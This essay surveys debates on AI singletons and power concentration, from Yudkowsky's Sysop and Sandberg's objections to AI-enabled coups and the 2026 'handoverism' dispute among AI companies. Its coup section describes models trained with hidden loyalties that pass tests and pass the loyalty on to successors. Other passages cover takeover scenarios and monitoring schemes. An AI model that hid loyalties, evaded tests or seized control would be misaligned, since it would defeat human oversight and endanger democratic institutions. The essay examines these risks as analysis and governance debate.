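- A state, a small group or one person with a decisive lead in technology could harm everyone else or take most of the world's resources.
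- Evolution favours whatever spreads best, which may be nothing that anyone values. A singleton could change which traits succeed.

The third example is a little odd, because a group that took nearly everything might itself be a singleton. Bostrom argued that a singleton formed beforehand could have shared the benefits more fairly, so the example is an argument for forming one early and by agreement.

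Bostrom also saw risks in a singleton, writing that "All the eggs are in one basket." When one state adopts a ruinous economic system, other states may overtake or invade it, some of its people may leave, and better ideas may reach it from abroad. Its people can also see from flourishing neighbours that life could be different. A bad singleton would have no neighbours to provide these checks. Bostrom suggested that a good singleton could keep different societies alive inside itself as a precaution, though it could presumably later stop doing so. He added that a singleton might be inefficient and that creating one by force could be dangerous.

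Suppose, with invented numbers, that a good singleton is worth 100, a bad one nothing and a divided world 60. If singletons last forever, creating one now is worthwhile only if its chance of being good exceeds 60%. Waiting looks better still, because a divided world can unite later, while nobody can undo a permanent singleton. But a divided world that may destroy itself in the meantime is worth less than 60, so people who expect a catastrophe soon, as Yudkowsky did, will accept a much riskier singleton than people who don't.

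### Yudkowsky's Sysop

Yudkowsky named his singleton the Sysop, after the system operators who ran computer bulletin boards. It would be a superintelligence that controlled all the matter in the solar system, roughly as an operating system controls a computer. It would divide resources equally and let people do as they liked, except that it would stop anyone, however intelligent, from harming others without their consent.

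Yudkowsky made the case for a single power on 13 March 2000, in a reply to den Otter, who wanted to upload himself and trust nobody. He asked den Otter to imagine that a thousand people had all become superintelligent. If attack were easier than defence, he argued, they would fight until only one was left. To prevent this they would need a peace treaty, but they couldn't trust any human judge to enforce it, so they would end up building a Sysop anyway.

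The next day, answering a subscriber called sayke, Yudkowsky gave each of the thousand a 0.1% chance of winning the fight. He thought a trusted Sysop might have a 30% chance of working.

This comparison is less one-sided than it looks, because the winner of the fight gets the whole solar system, while each person under a Sysop gets a thousandth of it. If value were proportional to resources, the fight would have an expected value of 0.1% of the solar system and the Sysop only 0.03%. In his reply to den Otter, Yudkowsky had already denied that anyone could have a thousand times as much fun with a thousand times as much mass. If value rises with the square root of resources, for example, the Sysop is more than nine times better than the fight. Feynman had doubted in 1997 that conquest would be worthwhile, for much the same reason.

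Yudkowsky spent less effort on the alternatives. When Sayke suggested mutually assured destruction, Yudkowsky replied that it would not work for nanotechnology or superintelligences, but did not explain why. He also thought nobody could run far enough away from a hostile superintelligence. But he estimated that the Sysop would probably fail too, and he and den Otter agreed that a superintelligence might wipe everyone out.

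### Who would choose its values?

Den Otter asked who would monitor the Sysop. He compared it to a government that gave everyone an implant to correct harmful behaviour, and asked why greater intelligence should make such coercion acceptable.

Yudkowsky answered that people object to giving governments such power because humans evolved to be corruptible. He thought an AI was no more likely to become corrupt than a robot was to start lusting after women. He also believed that a mind far enough above human level could see which moral decisions were objectively correct, and that anyone clever enough would agree. The programmers' moral ideas would only be suggestions, in case the AI found no objective morality.

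His answer about corruption covers an AI that starts out good and then goes bad, but not one that has the wrong goals from the beginning. He also assumes that programmers design the mind from scratch, whereas today's models learn from human writing and could pick up human habits that nobody intended.

Yudkowsky considered giving the programmers an override. He decided against it because he thought public anxiety about an override would do more harm than not having one. An override would have protected people from a mistaken Sysop, but whoever held it could have ruled the world.

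### Could a controller keep up?

Sandberg made a different argument against the Sysop on 3 August 2001, comparing it to an enlightened despot. Sandberg argued that enlightened despots cannot exist because they would need accurate information about what everybody wants. An all-knowing AI would have to handle about as much information as all of society, so it would be a large part of society and would itself need watching. It would also have to grow whenever anything else became more complex. Either it would hold everyone else back, or society would spend most of its resources on monitoring itself.

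Brian Atkins of the Singularity Institute, rather than Yudkowsky, replied that day. Atkins thought the Sysop needed to be only as intelligent as the most intelligent being it watched. It would examine each new thing once and remember the result, and it could send copies of itself wherever society spread. He expected it to be a fairly stable background cost, like electricity or government.

Remembering results works for individual things, but dangers often come from combinations, and a thousand harmless things make almost half a million pairs. However, Sandberg's despot tries to satisfy everyone, while the Sysop mainly has to stop people from harming one another. Police can prevent a murder without knowing what the whole town wants. Atkins compared the Sysop to the US Constitution, which rules some things out without limiting what people build on top of it.

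Sandberg also expected some threats to be undecidable, meaning that no finite computation could show whether they were dangerous. Atkins answered that the Sysop could simulate anything smaller than itself and see what it did. Sandberg's argument was stronger, because computer scientists proved long ago that no program can predict, for every other program, whether it will ever do a particular thing. A simulation that has run harmlessly for a year may still do harm the next day. The Sysop could forbid everything it could not prove safe, but then it would hold society back, as Sandberg feared.

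### Sysop or extinction?

Atkins had asked what stable future there could be "if not Sysop or total death". Sandberg replied that the dilemma rests on two debatable assumptions: that certain technologies are instantly and thoroughly devastating, and that the only way to handle them is to keep them in as few hands as possible. He preferred a society that never settles down, in which disasters happen and people develop countermeasures. He admitted that this was messy and hard to analyse, and thought simple solutions had an unfair advantage because they are easy to grasp.

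Atkins was unconvinced. He wrote that surviving the nuclear age so far did not mean people would survive once six billion individuals held far greater powers. Sandberg's alternative works only if no disaster is final, which brings the argument back to his first assumption. Sandberg had shown only that the choice might be false.

Another subscriber, Alex Future Bokov, had offered a more definite alternative the year before. In his "EarthWeb", named after a science-fiction novel, people would make decisions together through markets and reputations. Bokov saw no reason why nanotechnology couldn't enforce a human consensus as effectively as it could enforce an AI's will. This was a good point because it separated the power to enforce decisions from the right to make them.

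In his reply of 19 September 2000, Yudkowsky argued that such powerful machinery would need a superintelligence to run it, because someone would soon break into anything simpler. He also thought it was too much power for any group of humans, even everyone on the planet. He expected an EarthWeb to begin with "six billion people shouting their prejudices at top volume". In other words, he trusted a well-built AI more than he trusted democracy. Bokov's supporters could reply that Yudkowsky's confidence rested on a machine that nobody had built.

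### From plan to prediction

In March 2000 Yudkowsky told den Otter that the rational choice was to develop a Sysop as fast as possible and deploy it immediately. By June 2001 his emphasis had changed. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) hoped for a "Transition Guide", a friendly AI that would have to decide how much of the future it should determine, and even whether it should acquire such power at all. In August 2001 Atkins told Sandberg that the institute had removed nearly all references to the Sysop from its website months earlier, and that "Transition Guide" was the new term.

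The Australian writer Damien Broderick still found the idea offensive and suggested names such as Custodian or Steward. Yudkowsky objected on 6 December 2001 that these words made people imagine a tribal chief who would boss them around. He argued that an AI with no wish to interfere could be as impartial as a law of physics. He described the Sysop as "a *prediction*, not a *decision*", because the first friendly superintelligence would decide whether the world needed one. He used the scenario to show that the problem of war between superhuman minds had at least one known solution.

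His change of mind did not answer den Otter. In the 2000 version, a few programmers would choose a government for everyone, while in the 2001 version they would build a machine to choose it. Nobody else would have a vote in either case.

### Could several AIs check one another?

In May 2004, Mark Waser proposed on SL4, another mailing list, having several friendly AIs as a safeguard. If one changed its own goals in a way that looked like an improvement but later turned out to be catastrophic, three others that had not made the same change could outvote it and persuade it to go back.

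Yudkowsky replied on 30 May by quoting a letter he had sent Drexler a year earlier. He compared AIs to messengers. People send several messengers because any one may fall ill, and humans cannot merge into one big messenger with spare organs, as AIs perhaps can. Suppose a messenger has three vital organs, each with a 10% chance of failing. Two messengers travelling separately both fail about 7% of the time. A merged messenger with two of each organ fails only when both copies of the same organ fail, which happens about 3% of the time.

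The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that failures are independent and that merging adds no new weakness. A merged messenger carries one set of orders, and if those orders are wrong, its spare organs help it deliver them anyway. Waser was worried about a mistake in the goals, and in that case separate minds might be more useful than spare organs.

Yudkowsky made a better argument in the same letter. He imagined one AI that cares only about paperclips and another that cares only about staples. If they are equally strong, they may avoid a fight by dividing the solar system between them, including everything humans were using. The two AIs would check each other's power without protecting people. Checks and balances among AIs help humans only if some of the AIs care about humans or need something from them.

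#### Civilisation as the superintelligence

Some of the old circle preferred many AIs anyway. Christine Peterson, a co-founder of the Foresight Institute, and her colleagues Miller and Duettmann argued in *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks* (2017) that civilisation is already a superintelligence, made of people, companies and machines that serve many different ends. They thought that because people usually trade and cooperate only when they expect to benefit, civilisation tends, imperfectly, to move in directions that help some without harming others. They wanted many AIs, working for different owners, to join this system.

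They criticised Bostrom and Yudkowsky for trying to design a perfect dictator. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, they thought political philosophy had advanced when people stopped asking who should rule and started asking whether there must be a single ruler. They also argued that if programmers can control the first superintelligence well enough to give it the right goal, they can also keep it from taking over. This is a good reply to programmers who say they have no choice, but it is less useful against those who want to take over or who expect a less careful group to do so next month.

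Peterson and colleagues wanted an automatic network of watchers that also watched one another. The network would reveal information to humans only when something met a criterion everyone had agreed on in advance. Their precedent was ThinThread, a system at the US National Security Agency that kept personal data encrypted unless a judge found probable cause. The agency cancelled it shortly before the attacks of September 2001 and eventually replaced it with one that lacked those protections.

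All sides would have to switch on the new network at the same moment, since whoever had it first might attack. Peterson and colleagues admitted that they had no simple answer to this problem, and they agreed with Bostrom that a sudden takeoff was more likely than a slow one. Their plan also needed computers that attackers could not break into, which the world still lacks. In *The Silent Consensus* (2026), Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, describes critical weaknesses that AI had just found in some of the internet's core infrastructure.

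As a partial answer to the problem of paperclips and staples, they proposed gradually giving everyone tradeable rights to unclaimed resources in space, so that people would still have something to trade if their work lost its value. But a property right is worth something only while somebody enforces it, and the AIs would have to keep respecting the claims of people they no longer needed.

### Coups with obedient machines

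Yudkowsky told sayke that he would almost certainly not trust him with a Sysop's power, even if he could read sayke's source code. For years afterwards, most work on AI risk was about machines that would not obey, but the older fear of what people might do with obedient machines has since returned. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes in detail how a small group, or even one person, might use AI to seize power in an established democracy.

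Their argument starts from what a coup needs today. Soldiers have to follow the plotters' orders and officials have to keep the country running, and if enough of them refuse, the coup fails. AI that can do their jobs removes the need for their consent. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways in which this could happen:

1. **Open loyalty.** A head of state replaces soldiers and officials with AI, perhaps saying that rivals are doing the same. The systems obey him personally and not the law. When he later ignores a court or cancels an election, there is nobody left in the chain of command to refuse.
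2. **Secret loyalty.** A senior figure at an AI company trains a hidden allegiance into a model, which behaves normally in tests. The model helps to build its successors and passes the allegiance on. Governments and armies adopt these systems because they are the best available, and the systems act together once they control enough.
3. **Exclusive access.** During a period of very fast progress, a few people at one project have AI far better than anyone else's at hacking, planning and designing weapons. They use it before outsiders know that it exists.

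The first two do not require a lead over foreign rivals. Sandberg's four conditions for a dominant technology matter less for a domestic coup, because the plotters already have access to the institutions they want to capture, and nuclear weapons do not protect a parliament from its own army.

Guarding against a tyrannical AI and guarding against human tyrants require partly opposite safeguards. Making an AI obedient reduces the risk that it will seize power, but makes it more useful to a person trying to do so. An AI that refuses illegal orders would protect better against coups, but it might also refuse correction by its legitimate operators. Davidson and his colleagues want developers to train models not to assist with coups, let outsiders check the models for secret loyalties, and give more than one group access to the strongest systems.

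There have been many human tyrants but no AI ones, so the danger of a human ruler rests on fewer assumptions. A human ruler would probably want at least some people to live well, whereas an AI with the wrong goals might have no use for anyone. But the two dangers can occur together. A plotter who has replaced human soldiers with machines has to trust the machines, because he can no longer use people to keep them in check. If the AI running them has goals of its own, it may be able to take power simply by waiting until he has given it an army.

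### One project or several?

If AI could make coups easy, it matters how many organisations have the best systems. Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to have one national project. In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, Hadshar and Davidson argued that such a merger would end the race among Western labs but might intensify the race with China. A single project might have better security, but it would also be a more valuable target for spies. Hadshar and Davidson were more confident that a merger would concentrate power, which was their main reason for leaning against it.

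Some disasters can happen if only one AI project fails, while others require several to fail. Suppose each project has an independent 5% chance of going badly wrong. If one escaped AI is enough for a catastrophe, the risk is 5% with one project and about 14% with three. But if an army buys its AI from all three, and a coup requires secret loyalties in the AI from at least two, the risk of a coup is about 0.7%, compared with 5% with a single supplier.

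People who mostly fear losing control of an AI have a reason to want one careful project, while people who mostly fear coups have a reason to want several. Having several helps less if they share staff, methods and training data, because they will then tend to fail together. Distillation could even copy some unwanted behaviour from one company's model to another's.

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), Bostrom suggested letting one or more companies develop AGI under government regulation, and allowing people all over the world to buy shares in them. This would avoid both a national project and a world government. He compared his model with a new Manhattan Project and with international bodies modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory, and Intelsat, the satellite consortium. One advantage of his model is that governments could adopt it quickly, because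 it uses existing company law and property rights.

Wide ownership would reduce the extreme inequality he had worried about in 2005. It might also make sabotage less attractive, since a state with a large stake in a data centre would lose money by bombing it. Anthropic's stock market listing was a step towards wider ownership, but shares go to people with savings. If the company had been divided equally among everyone on Earth, each person's share would have been worth roughly $210 after the first day of trading. Small shareholders also have little say in how most companies operate, and foreign owners would depend on the goodwill of the company's home government. When the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026, foreign shareholders could not have kept them online.

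### The dispute of November 2026

The question that den Otter put to Yudkowsky became a public quarrel among AI companies in the autumn of 2026. In October, Ball told an audience at Harvard that the industry had a "silent consensus" that machines would replace people as the main force in society, and he urged his listeners to reject it. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he thought people felt this outcome was inevitable, but he did not think they agreed it was good.

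*Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes an unnamed lab employee who said that rule by an AI was not his preferred outcome, but that he saw no other option and thought it much better than everybody dying. Atkins had described the same choice, between the Sysop and total death, and Yudkowsky had also presented the outcome as a prediction rather than a decision. Sandberg replied that treating the alternatives as settled discourages people from looking for others. His objection still applies, and it is stronger now because the people who build the systems can help make their own prediction come true.

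Critics call the view "handoverism". Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, defines it as the belief that humanity should give an all-powerful AI ultimate control over its future. He cites Teslo's estimate that 30–40% of people in AI safety support this, but she had lived in San Francisco for only about three weeks when she wrote her essay, so the number is at best a rough impression. Supporters also disagree about what they want. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, lists five versions, including a "Night Watchman", which sounds like the Sysop, and a "Parliament of Angels", which sounds like Waser's committee. Parekh would rather have billions of AIs working for eight billion people.

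On 25 November Axios made the dispute about Anthropic. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some of the company's employees thought humanity would, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. She cited unnamed people familiar with internal discussions. According to Mills, supporters of the idea compare it to using self-driving cars. They think that once statistics show a machine is safer than people, refusing to use it becomes irrational or even unethical.

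She also listed remarks by Amodei. He had said in February that people would want to hand life-critical decisions to AI, and in 2024 that AI systems might one day direct human researchers. His essay *Machines of Loving Grace* mentioned an economy in which AI distributed resources according to what it thought worth rewarding in people. But he had also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. A company spokesperson replied that Amodei had often argued for human control and that Anthropic trains its Claude models not to undermine human oversight.

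Rivals disagreed without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, by then Meta's top AI leader, wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wanted people to have agency over the future. At a conference that month, he called a gradual handover a "terrible idea".

Amodei answered Axios the same day, calling it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender free will (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). He thought AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes", and compared rule by AI to autocracy, which would be wrong even if it were more efficient. He said Axios had confused letting AI govern society with letting it finish a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also wanted limits on AI that builds its own successors without enough human supervision. Axios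 stood by its report.

Amodei in turn accused his rivals of repeating slogans about human control without doing anything different in their products, according to Mills's *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (2026). The Straits Times reported in *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) that he did not address his earlier remarks.

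His distinction between governing and completing a task accounts for most of those remarks, but not all. Amodei's remark about AI deciding who gets what in an economy is an exception, because that is one of the main things governments do, though he had presented it as one possibility and suggested that the rules could come from human values. The distinction could also weaken over time. A state that lets AI audit taxes, assess benefits and plan policing has handed over only tasks, but after enough of them its ministers may no longer understand what they are approving. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears a world in which nobody understands finance or politics any more.

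The companies may disagree less than their leaders' words suggest. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, argues that most AI companies know people do not want a handover, but have no better plan for what happens after superintelligence. He considers not building it the only alternative that is no worse. Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, proposes another plan, in which people use trusted AIs to monitor the others and keep any dangerous ones too weak to threaten the world. Mowshowitz points out that this would require limiting the speed of progress, and Barak does not know a good way to do that.

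"Human control" also leaves open which humans are in control. A model that perfectly obeyed one chief executive would be under human control, but it would also be what someone plotting to seize power needed. Amodei's insistence on democratic processes rules this out in principle, but voters and legislators can supervise only what they can see, and labs do most of their work with their strongest models in private. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, wants governments to receive reports on how much the companies have automated their own work.
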